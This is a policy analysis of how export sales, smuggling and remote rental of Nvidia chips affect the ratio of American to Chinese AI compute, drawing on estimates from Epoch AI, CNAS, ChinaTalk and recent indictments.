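Prices give a rough check on these assumptions. At the reported price of $22,500 per B30A, China would spend about $51 billion in the conservative case and about $140 billion in the aggressive one, in which it overtakes the United States. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from data-centre processors was projected at $155 billion for its 2025–26 financial year. Chinese companies might well have found $51 billion, but in the aggressive case they would spend nearly as much in one year as Nvidia was projected to earn from all its data-centre customers the year before.

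The large ratios at the top of the table are also fragile, because they depend on an accurate estimate of China's own chip output, which is very small. The institute averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 and added 50% for other Chinese firms. Using only the lower forecast would raise the ratio of 31 to 56, and using only the higher one would cut it to 22. The same change moves the conservative B30A ratio only between 4.2 and 3.8, because imported chips make up most of China's total in that scenario.

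The relative size of the fall also depends on the starting point. The ratio of 31 assumes no smuggling, which Washington has never achieved, so about 11.7 is a fairer starting point. Conservative sales cut the ratio to a third of that figure, compared with an eighth of 31.

### The same scenarios for the H200

In December 2025, as the administration prepared to approve a different chip, the H200, Khan, Burga and colleagues reran the model for the same institute in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster and larger memory. It is older than the Blackwell chips and provides less training compute per dollar, so the team changed three assumptions.

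China still spends as much as in the B30A scenarios, but each dollar buys only 70 per cent as much compute. A Chinese government subsidy of up to $15 billion makes up some of the difference. The B30A study had assumed that American sellers and the Chinese state would cover the whole extra cost. Smuggling continues alongside legal sales because Blackwell chips are still banned and still worth smuggling. The team calculated every scenario for both 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

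With no exports or smuggling, the United States gains 21 times as much compute as China in 8-bit arithmetic and 49 times as much in 4-bit. Unlimited H200 sales reduce that ratio to between 4.0 and 1.3 in 8-bit and between 6.7 and 2.1 in 4-bit, depending on Chinese demand and on whether supply is fixed. One sentence in the report mistakenly gives the lower range for 4-bit, and the report's summary gives the bottom of that range as 1.2 rather than the main text's 1.3. Neither error affects the main finding that unlimited sales of an older chip reduce the ratio almost as much as sales of a new one.

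These scenarios have not happened. They assume no limit on quantity, but the January 2026 rule capped H200 sales, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

### How the choice of measure changes the ratio

The two studies start from ratios of 31, 21 and 49 for the same chips in the same year. A computer can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less accurate. A B300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second or 5,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Chinese chips and the H200 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic.

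The B30A study used the regulators' unit, total processing performance, which rates a chip at the number of bits that gives the highest score. A B300 scores 60,000 for 4-bit work and 40,000 for 8-bit work, so counting only 8-bit work lowers the American total by a third and the ratio from 31 to 21. If developers can make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, every chip that supports it counts for three times its 8-bit value. Khan and colleagues assumed that 70 per cent of American compute supports it, which multiplies the 8-bit total by 2.4 and raises the ratio to 49.

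The 8-bit figure was the more realistic of the two at the end of 2025. The team knew of no leading developer using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train a large model. In inference, an H200 can store a model's weights in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in 8, which provides much of the benefit of 4-bit computing because memory is usually the bottleneck. The American lead would grow if developers learned to train in 4 bits.

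The American lead is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, which is a better guide than processing performance to how many users each country can serve. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 23 per cent of a B300's processing performance but 40 per cent of its memory bandwidth. If all Chinese chips resembled the 910C and all American chips the B300, a 31-to-1 American lead in processing performance would be about 18 to 1 in memory bandwidth.

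Peak speed is also a poor guide to what a chip does in practice. On paper, a 910C has about 76 per cent of an H100's speed. Researchers at DeepSeek found that it performs about 60 per cent as well, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Applying that discount to all Chinese-made chips would raise the ratio from 31 to about 39.

| Measure of the same chips, with no exports or smuggling | Ratio |
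|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (rough calculation) | 18 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 21 |
| Total processing performance | 31 |
| Total processing performance, Chinese chips discounted for real-world speed (rough calculation) | 39 |
| 4-bit arithmetic where chips support it | 49 |

These differences shrink once the rival has imported many American chips. If China gets 1.3 million H100e from abroad, discounting its own chips raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.7.

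Comparisons between individual chips can mislead even more. Nvidia has advertised a Blackwell system as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. Khan and colleagues attribute a factor of 2 to comparing 4-bit work on one chip with 8-bit work on the other, 3.5 to linking the H200s in small groups, and 2.5 to ignoring price. Removing all three leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The correction for linking is the weakest, because it relies on a way of connecting 256 chips that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Industry experts told the team that without such links a Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times better value for running a typical large model.

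### One year's chips and all the chips a country has

Both studies count only chips made in 2026. The B30A study also cites a finding from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about five times China's total supercomputing capacity. That paper compiled data on more than 500 systems, covering an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. The ratio can be 5 for total capacity and 31 for one year's new chips, but writers often confuse the two measures. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited the institute's work as showing that unrestricted sales would shrink the American advantage in "installed" compute from more than 10 to between 1.2 and 5, although the institute had calculated the effect on a single year's chips.

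The effect on the stock is smaller. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's stock at roughly 2.8 million H100e. Suppose the United States starts the year with five times that, or 14 million, and each country then adds the chips from one of the B30A scenarios with expanding supply.

| Scenario | Ratio for the year's new chips | Ratio for all chips at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
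| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31 | 9.8 |
| Exports banned, some smuggling | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| B30A sales, conservative | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| B30A sales, baseline | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| All American companies sell, aggressive | 1.6 | 2.2 |

A ban would roughly double the American lead in total compute, while conservative sales would leave it slightly below its starting level. Total compute changes this fast because a year's production now exceeds everything installed before. That may also explain why newer estimates of the ratio between the two countries' total compute are higher than 5. Phillips-Robins and Tan (April 2026) estimated the ratio at between 9 and 12 in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

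Estimates of China's stock are also uncertain. ChinaTalk reached 2.8 million H100e by two independent methods, one based on supply and one on demand, but expressed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. In the demand-side article, Nick Corvino first calculates that China needs at least 558,000 H100e to train its models and serve their users. Corvino then reaches 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet delivers only 20 per cent of what it could, because many chips are in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. At 40 per cent, the same demand would imply half as many chips. The ratio of American to Chinese installed chips is also a poor guide to the ratio of work done unless American companies leave the same share of their capacity idle.

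### The ratio collapses while the gap hardly moves

With expanding supply, the extra access needed to bring the ratio from a starting value R0 down to R is a simple fraction of the leader's compute:

A / L = 1 / R − 1 / R0

To cut the leader's advantage from 31 times to 10 times, the rival needs additional computing power equal to 1/10 − 1/31, or 6.8 per cent, of the leader's yearly supply. Using the B30A study's figures for 2026, that is about 1.3 million H100e, the equivalent of 1.3 million H200s.

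| Ratio after the extra access | Extra H100e needed if supply expands | Share of the leader's yearly supply | Absolute gap that remains | Extra H100e needed if supply is fixed (k = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (start) | 0 | 0% | 18.9 million | 0 |
| 20 | 0.35 million | 2% | 18.6 million | 0.33 million |
| 10 | 1.3 million | 7% | 17.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 17% | 15.7 million | 2.9 million |
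| 2 | 9.2 million | 47% | 9.8 million | 6.7 million |
| 1 | 18.9 million | 97% | None | 10.8 million |

When the ratio falls by two thirds, from 31 to 10, the absolute gap shrinks by 7 per cent. The ratio starts so high only because China makes so little computing power at home, so the first imports lower it sharply. To bring the ratio down to 2, China would have to import nearly half as much computing power as the leader gained all year.

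Fixed supply barely affects the break-even point at high ratios but matters a great deal near parity. It could matter even more for the H200. In a later analysis, the Institute for Progress estimates that if the supply of high-bandwidth memory cannot grow, making 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 of the much faster Blackwell B200s. The United States would then lose 1.7 units of compute for every unit China gains. At that rate, China would need 7 million H100e to reach parity in new chips, compared with 18.9 million if supply expands.

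The choice between the ratio and the gap depends on what compute is supposed to decide, and a policy claim about the lag needs the ratio. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the ratio stays constant, a fall in the ratio from 31 to 10 shortens the lag from 18 months to 12. If the rival acquired another 1.3 million H100e, the ratio would fall to 6 and the lag would shorten by less than three more months. The first chips a rival acquires therefore shorten the lag the most, which favours strict enforcement if the goal is a long lead.

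To estimate how much work American AI can do, analysts need the total computing power available to American users, not its ratio to the rival's total or the gap between the two. If supply expands to cover exports, the American total stays the same. If supply is fixed, exports reduce it, and American users are harmed because they get fewer chips, regardless of who bought the others.

Whether a rival can reach a given threshold depends on how much compute it can bring together. McGuire considers exports to China of three million H200s in 2026, about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia would make that year. He calculates that they would give China more new compute than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If China's four largest cloud companies split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough to build a data centre about three times as powerful as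 the largest one running in late 2025, which belonged to the American company xAI. The exports would therefore remove a constraint on the largest Chinese training runs, even though they would be a small share of American output.

The gap also grows when neither country is gaining on the other. If both countries' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a ratio of 10 stays at 10 while the gap grows 2.5-fold. CSIS reported its estimate for the end of 2025 both as a ratio (a threefold American advantage) and as a gap (9.5 million more chips). It warned that analysts tend to measure "what is easily quantifiable, not what matters".

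### Where the figure of 11 to 1 comes from

Anthropic credits its figure of roughly 11 to 1 only to "one study". Judging by the numbers, the closest match is the B30A study's scenario in which exports are banned but some chips are smuggled, where the ratio is 11.2 with fixed supply and 11.7 with expanding supply. The stock estimate of 9 to 12 by Phillips-Robins and Tan would also fit, but it describes early 2026, while Anthropic's figure assumes tighter restrictions.

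If the match is right, Anthropic's figure of 11 already allows for partial access. It assumes that Washington blocks all sales but that smugglers still take 4 per cent of American output, the same share as in 2024. With perfect enforcement, the same model gives 31. Anthropic's figure therefore assumes weaker enforcement than its wording suggests.

The scenario, however, counts only one year's new chips, while Anthropic writes about the compute America will "have", which suggests the total stock. If the stock ratio starts at 5, a year of new chips at a ratio of 11.7 raises it to 7.5. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is a lag of 10 or 11 months, just short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's forecast. New chips would have to stay at 11.7 for two more years of fast growth before the stock ratio came close to 11, and Anthropic is writing about 2028.

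Rented chips are a bigger omission. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute. That would reduce an American lead of 11 to 1 to about 7 to 1, before subtracting the rented chips from the American total. The November 2026 rule on rental may prevent some of this renting.

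### Selling chips by a target ratio

If the ratio of American to Chinese compute is what matters, the government could set a target ratio and adjust exports to meet it. Phillips-Robins and Tan, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, propose this as a compromise for an administration that wants to sell chips to China. The government would approve only chips about as good as the best that Chinese companies can make in commercial quantities, and cap the number so that total American compute stays at about 8 or 9 times China's. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei in China without giving Chinese developers the benefit of every American advance. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, prefers a stricter rule that would stop exports whenever the ratio falls below 10.

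The January 2026 rule instead limits China's purchases of each type of chip to half of what American buyers have bought. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 per cent of them to American customers, so China could buy up to 850,000. Including a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD would bring the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a similar figure of 890,000, while Phillips-Robins and Tan think the rule could allow as many as two million. In the B30A study's smuggling scenario, 900,000 H200s would cut the ratio for new chips from 11.7 to 7.6, and two million would cut it to 5.3. Because the rule caps each chip type separately, the ratio would fall further if regulators approved newer models on the same terms.

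A target ratio is hard to administer because the government must know China's total compute. Officials would have to estimate how many chips are already installed, how long they last, how many Chinese factories make and how many smugglers bring in. Small errors in the estimate greatly change how many chips China may buy. Suppose the target is 8.5 and the United States has 30 million H100e. If the true ratio is 12, China can buy about a million H100e before reaching the target. If the true ratio is 9, it can buy only about 200,000. Permitted sales therefore vary fivefold across the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan give for the current ratio. Under Moolenaar's rule, China could buy half a million H100e at one end of that range and none at the other.

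Moolenaar proposes that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one bad estimate would govern a year's orders. Later corrections could stop further sales but not recover the chips already sold. For example, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the rules changed in 2023. Phillips-Robins and Tan conclude that officials must decide in advance whether they would rather err by selling too much or too little, and set the target accordingly.

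Even with better intelligence, a fixed ratio would still let China's compute grow as fast as America's. That suits a government that wants to preserve a lead in time, but it would not keep China below a fixed threshold, such as the compute needed to train a model that can break into well-defended networks.

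## How much smuggling would overturn the claim?

Nobody records how many chips smugglers bring into China, so analysts infer the number from known cases. The high end of the fullest estimate is more than five times the low end, but even a range that wide can settle a claim about compute if it lies entirely on one side of the break-even point.

### From known cases to a total

The fullest estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Smugglers divert chips from the lawful supply chain outside China and resell them inside the country, so Epoch AI estimated the flow separately at each end and combined the results. The study covers chips and servers that physically reached China by the end of 2025. It excludes smuggled memory and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

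To estimate how many chips leave the supply chain, Epoch AI used indictments and investigative journalism to build a database of alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025. Its twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the H100e total. One concerns people linked to the American server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000 H100e). The remaining ten, the smallest of which involves a student with six chips, total about 30,000 H100e.

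This total may be too high, because courts have tested few of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of the chips missing from Megaspeed. It subtracted roughly another fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting. The total may also be far too low, because investigators and journalists probably miss most smuggling. To correct for this, Epoch AI assumed a detection rate (the share of smuggled chips that has come to light) with a central value of about 25 per cent, or about four smuggled chips for every known one.

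The published inputs allow a rough reconstruction. The midpoints of the ranges are 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the smaller cases bring the total to 191,000. Subtracting a fifth leaves 153,000, and dividing that by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's own median for this side is lower, at 530,000, partly because it also discounts the smaller cases.

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation rather than relying on midpoints. In this method, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is. For diversion, 90 per cent of the totals fell between 180,000 and 1.6 million H100e. The reconstruction shows that uncertainty about the detection rate alone can produce nearly all of that spread.

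| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled H100e implied by the known cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI took its estimate from studies of other offences, which suggest that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It argues that detection should be easier for chips than for some other smuggled goods because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

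There are also reasons to expect a lower rate. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes BIS, which enforces the controls, as short of money, and estimates that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement. Epoch AI gives the upper limit as 80 per cent in its main text and 60 per cent in a note, but the central value is about the same in both.

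### Counting the sellers in China

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 and the *New York Times* found nearly 100. Epoch AI, using a method from CNAS, multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for the number of chips each one handles.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, while other buyers arrange their own imports, which brings the total to about 144,000. The simulation's average is higher because a few very large sellers can raise it a great deal.

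Reporters counted sellers less often in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to 20 to 200 sellers. It also allowed for much larger sellers during the surge that followed the ban on H20 chips. Over both years, the seller method gives a median total of 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the simulated totals from the two methods, giving more weight to diversion, where indictments supply specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

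The lower bound of that interval is higher than either method's own lower bound, because averaging usually pairs a low draw from one method with a higher draw from the other. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Five cases appear in both databases, and some of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on the Chinese market in 2025 may be those prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. If the errors are correlated, the lower bound should be closer to 200,000.

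Epoch AI is too confident in calling it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. A lognormal curve fitted to its diversion results gives about a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000, and a curve fitted to the seller results gives about one in ten.

### Three estimates with much the same evidence

CNAS and ChinaTalk had already made estimates. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes for 2024, small orders through resellers and large ones through cloud companies, and got a median of 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk added a simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of these figures into H100e.

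| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS's figure | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's total is slightly too high because it counted all of CNAS's 140,000 chips as H100s, although CNAS assumed that about a third were older, slower A100s. Correcting this would lower the total to about 415,000. Most of the remaining difference from Epoch AI comes from 2025. Epoch AI counted 30 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk for that year, and the gap widens to 54 per cent in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation.

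The three medians are close for studies of a hidden trade, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the studies share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its number of sellers and their usual volumes from CNAS, and it thanks analysts who worked on both earlier estimates for their comments. All three teams relied heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Supermicro charges as well, which led ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. If the newspapers or CNAS's assumptions about sellers are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

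CNAS offers one check that needs no simulation. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers may have listed the same chips. Still, the figure makes a 2024 total in the low hundreds of thousands more believable than 10,000 or a million. The studies have no similar check for 2025, which accounts for three quarters of Epoch AI's total.

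### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in South-East Asia and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally lawful, but Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, sets out the evidence that some of the chips went to China in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited it at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000, which Nvidia could not find, are the chips in Epoch AI's database.

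A chip that an auditor cannot find is not necessarily in China. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said Nvidia had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. Grunewald also reports that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

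On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

Huang's account became more cautious within two days (Hanson 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). On 1 December he told House investigators in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. His written statement to the Senate for 3 December said only that he had not believed it was doing so. At the hearing he publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Megaspeed had not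 wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. His admission confirms that smuggling happens, which he had long denied, but does not help estimate how much.

Five days later, in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accused a Chinese businessman of conspiring to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Gulf News reported in *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) that the indictment describes Megaspeed as a company that "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

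Without Megaspeed, total alleged diversion falls from 282,000 H100e to 171,000, or by 39 per cent. The estimate of all smuggling falls by less, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. In the rough reconstruction, the case accounts for only 29 per cent of the diversion estimate, and removing it would lower that estimate's median from 530,000 to about 375,000. The seller method does not depend on Megaspeed, so if the diversion estimate has 60 per cent of the weight, the combined median would fall from 660,000 to about 560,000.

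### The Supermicro case

The same indictment extends a case prosecutors brought in March 2026. They allege that a co-founder of Supermicro, a former sales manager and others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI notes that in the March indictment prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, sent in April and May 2025, although they say elsewhere that most of the servers went there. Grunewald adds some circumstantial support for that claim. The firm that received the servers was reportedly based in Bangkok, and running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred.

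A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October, AsiaOne reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while the former sales manager and the Chinese businessman are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals". The guilty plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but a trial may still change the alleged number of chips.

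| Allegations counted | H100e |
|---|---|
| All twelve cases | 282,000 |
| Without Megaspeed | 171,000 |
| Without Megaspeed, and with only the $510 million of Supermicro servers explicitly traced to China | about 59,000 |
| Without Megaspeed or Supermicro | about 30,000 |

The December indictment also suggests that Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. Epoch treated Megaspeed and Supermicro as separate cases because Megaspeed appeared to buy from other suppliers. Prosecutors now allege that the Chinese businessman financed servers for Megaspeed and worked with the Supermicro defendants. Even if the Supermicro total already included every missing Megaspeed chip, the sum would fall only to 171,000, the same as leaving Megaspeed out. A complete overlap is unlikely, since Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and most of the missing chips are newer Blackwells.

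Other reports suggest that the database is too small. Grunewald cites one in *The Information*, which relied on two people who know a former Megaspeed executive. They said the executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling, and nobody has shown how far it overlaps with the known cases. Epoch AI's estimate already allows for large undiscovered schemes, so even if the report is true, the total should not necessarily rise by 240,000. Discovering such a scheme may mean that the detection rate is now higher.

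### The break-even test

None of the three studies calculates how much smuggling would overturn a claim about the American lead, but their figures are enough to calculate it. The results below are arithmetic from published estimates, so they are only as accurate as those estimates.

Two of the inputs come from Epoch AI. It describes 660,000 H100e as roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which puts that stock at about 22 million. It also describes nearly 300,000 H100e as about a quarter of what China had bought lawfully or made at home, which puts that total at about 1.2 million. The AI Futures Project puts the American share of the world's chips in 2024 at 75 per cent, and applying that share to the 22 million gives an American total of 16.5 million.

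| Chips smuggled into China (H100e) | China's total | Ratio of American to Chinese compute | Lag if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 14 | 14 months |
| 290,000 (lower bound) | 1.5 million | 11 | 13 months |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 9 | 11 months |
| 1.6 million (upper bound) | 2.8 million | 6 | 9 months |

The median amount of smuggling cuts the ratio by about a third but shortens the lag by only two months. Leaving out Megaspeed, the most contested case, would make little difference to the national comparison, raising the ratio from 8.9 to 9.4.

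Each claim fails if smuggling reaches L / R − H, where L is the United States' 16.5 million H100e and H is the 1.2 million H100e from China's other chips.

| Claim about American compute | Smuggled H100e at which it fails | Multiple of the median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 times China's | 450,000 | 0.7 |
| At least 5 times China's | 2.1 million | 3 |
| At least 3 times China's | 4.3 million | 7 |
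| At least twice China's | 7.1 million | 11 |
| More than China's | 15.3 million | 23 |

Whether a tenfold lead survives depends on which smuggling estimate is right. It survives at Epoch AI's lower bound and fails at its median, while ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is almost exactly at the break-even point. This uncertainty complicates Moolenaar's proposal to stop licensed exports whenever the ratio drops below 10, because whether China could lawfully buy any chips would depend on the assumed detection rate for smuggling, which analysts have had to borrow from detection rates for tax evasion and fraud.

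A fivefold lead is safer, since even the upper bound of 1.6 million falls short of the 2.1 million needed to overturn it. Parity would take 23 times the median smuggling estimate, or about 14 times if supply is fixed and Americans lose three quarters of a chip for every one that China gains. On these figures, countries other than the United States and China have about 3.6 million H100e. If smugglers moved all of them to China, the United States would still have three times as much compute as China.

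The American total is the least certain of these inputs. The 75 per cent share describes 2024, and "roughly 3 per cent" could mean a world total from 19 to 26 million. ChinaTalk cites a lower world total of 20 million, which would give the United States 15 million. It also gives a higher count of China's other chips, about 460,000 H100e bought lawfully and 904,000 made at home. With these less favourable inputs, the ratio is 11 without smuggling, 7 at the median and 5 at the upper bound, and parity would still require smuggling about 21 times the median. Licensed sales since then have changed little. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington decided in December 2025 to allow them.

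The number of chips smuggled each year is also small compared with American purchases. The Institute for Progress's smuggling scenario for 2026, which gives a ratio of 11.7 for new chips, assumes about a million smuggled H100e, twice Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. If smuggling stayed at the 2025 level, the ratio would be about 18. If smuggling tripled from 2025 to 2026, as Epoch AI estimates it did from 2024 to 2025, the ratio would be between 9 and 10. Epoch AI makes no forecast, but notes that the authorities have recently disrupted several large smuggling operations.

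### Enough for a frontier model

Smuggling does much more to weaken the claim that China cannot train models near the frontier. To train one, as CSIS pointed out, a single lab needs only as many chips as the largest American training runs used, about 100,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than six times that, and its lower bound is nearly three times that. The median is about equal to all the chips that xAI, a leading American lab, had at the end of 2025.

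China may not have needed smugglers to reach that level. ChinaTalk estimates that China lawfully bought about 116,000 H800s before the rules changed in October 2023. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which is a handicap in a large training run. The lawful purchases may therefore have been barely enough. Smuggling gave China a comfortable margin and supplied some faster models that it could not buy lawfully.

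A national total of smuggled chips does not show that any lab can use them together. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000, so part of the supply is probably scattered among many buyers. ChinaTalk also doubts how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not repair them, though it leaves open whether other engineers could. The large smuggling cases suggest that some labs could use the chips together, since those cases involve complete servers in bulk.

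Public evidence that leading labs use these chips is thin and disputed. According to Chinese financing filings described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

The compute used in frontier training runs also grows fivefold a year. If all of that growth came from more or faster chips and a frontier run took 100,000 H100e in 2025, the equivalent run in 2026 would need 500,000, or three quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled chips. To stay near the frontier on smuggled chips, Chinese labs would have to pool most of the existing stock or keep acquiring more chips on a much larger scale.

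## What changes if the rival rents chips abroad?

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips that it rents in a Malaysian data centre. Such rentals add to China's compute, but the chips don't appear in counts of those located in China or owned by Chinese companies.

Even inside the United States, who owns chips is a poor guide to who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud providers, which rent out computers over a network. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Renting doesn't distort a comparison of countries by chip ownership when American labs use American clouds, but it does when Chinese labs use them.

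### Why renting was legal

In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rules covered sending a chip abroad but did not cover using one remotely.

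Buying chips is more restricted than renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at an address outside the country. BIS repeated this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Sending such chips to Alibaba's own data centre in Malaysia therefore required a licence, but Alibaba could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company next door without one. Buying and renting can be hard to distinguish. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, one of the companies it rents chips from, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

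The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited renting indirectly, by capping how many chips other countries could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap for each middle-tier country at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, although data centres run by vetted American companies could have exceeded it. By comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly bought 136,000 chips.

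The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would extend the export-control law of 2018 to remote access, which that law does not explicitly address, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, where it went to the Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has not passed it. The bill would allow BIS to restrict remote access but would not require it to, so renting would not automatically become illegal if the bill passed. A narrower proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, IANS reported in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

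The November 2026 rule does not depend on either bill, because it regulates the shipment of chips to data centres that will serve Chinese companies. It does not cover data centres in the United States, since a chip that goes from Nvidia to Virginia is never exported. Under the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will review applications case by case, so they may approve some. Data centres also need no licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, depends on such systems. A data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is really running.

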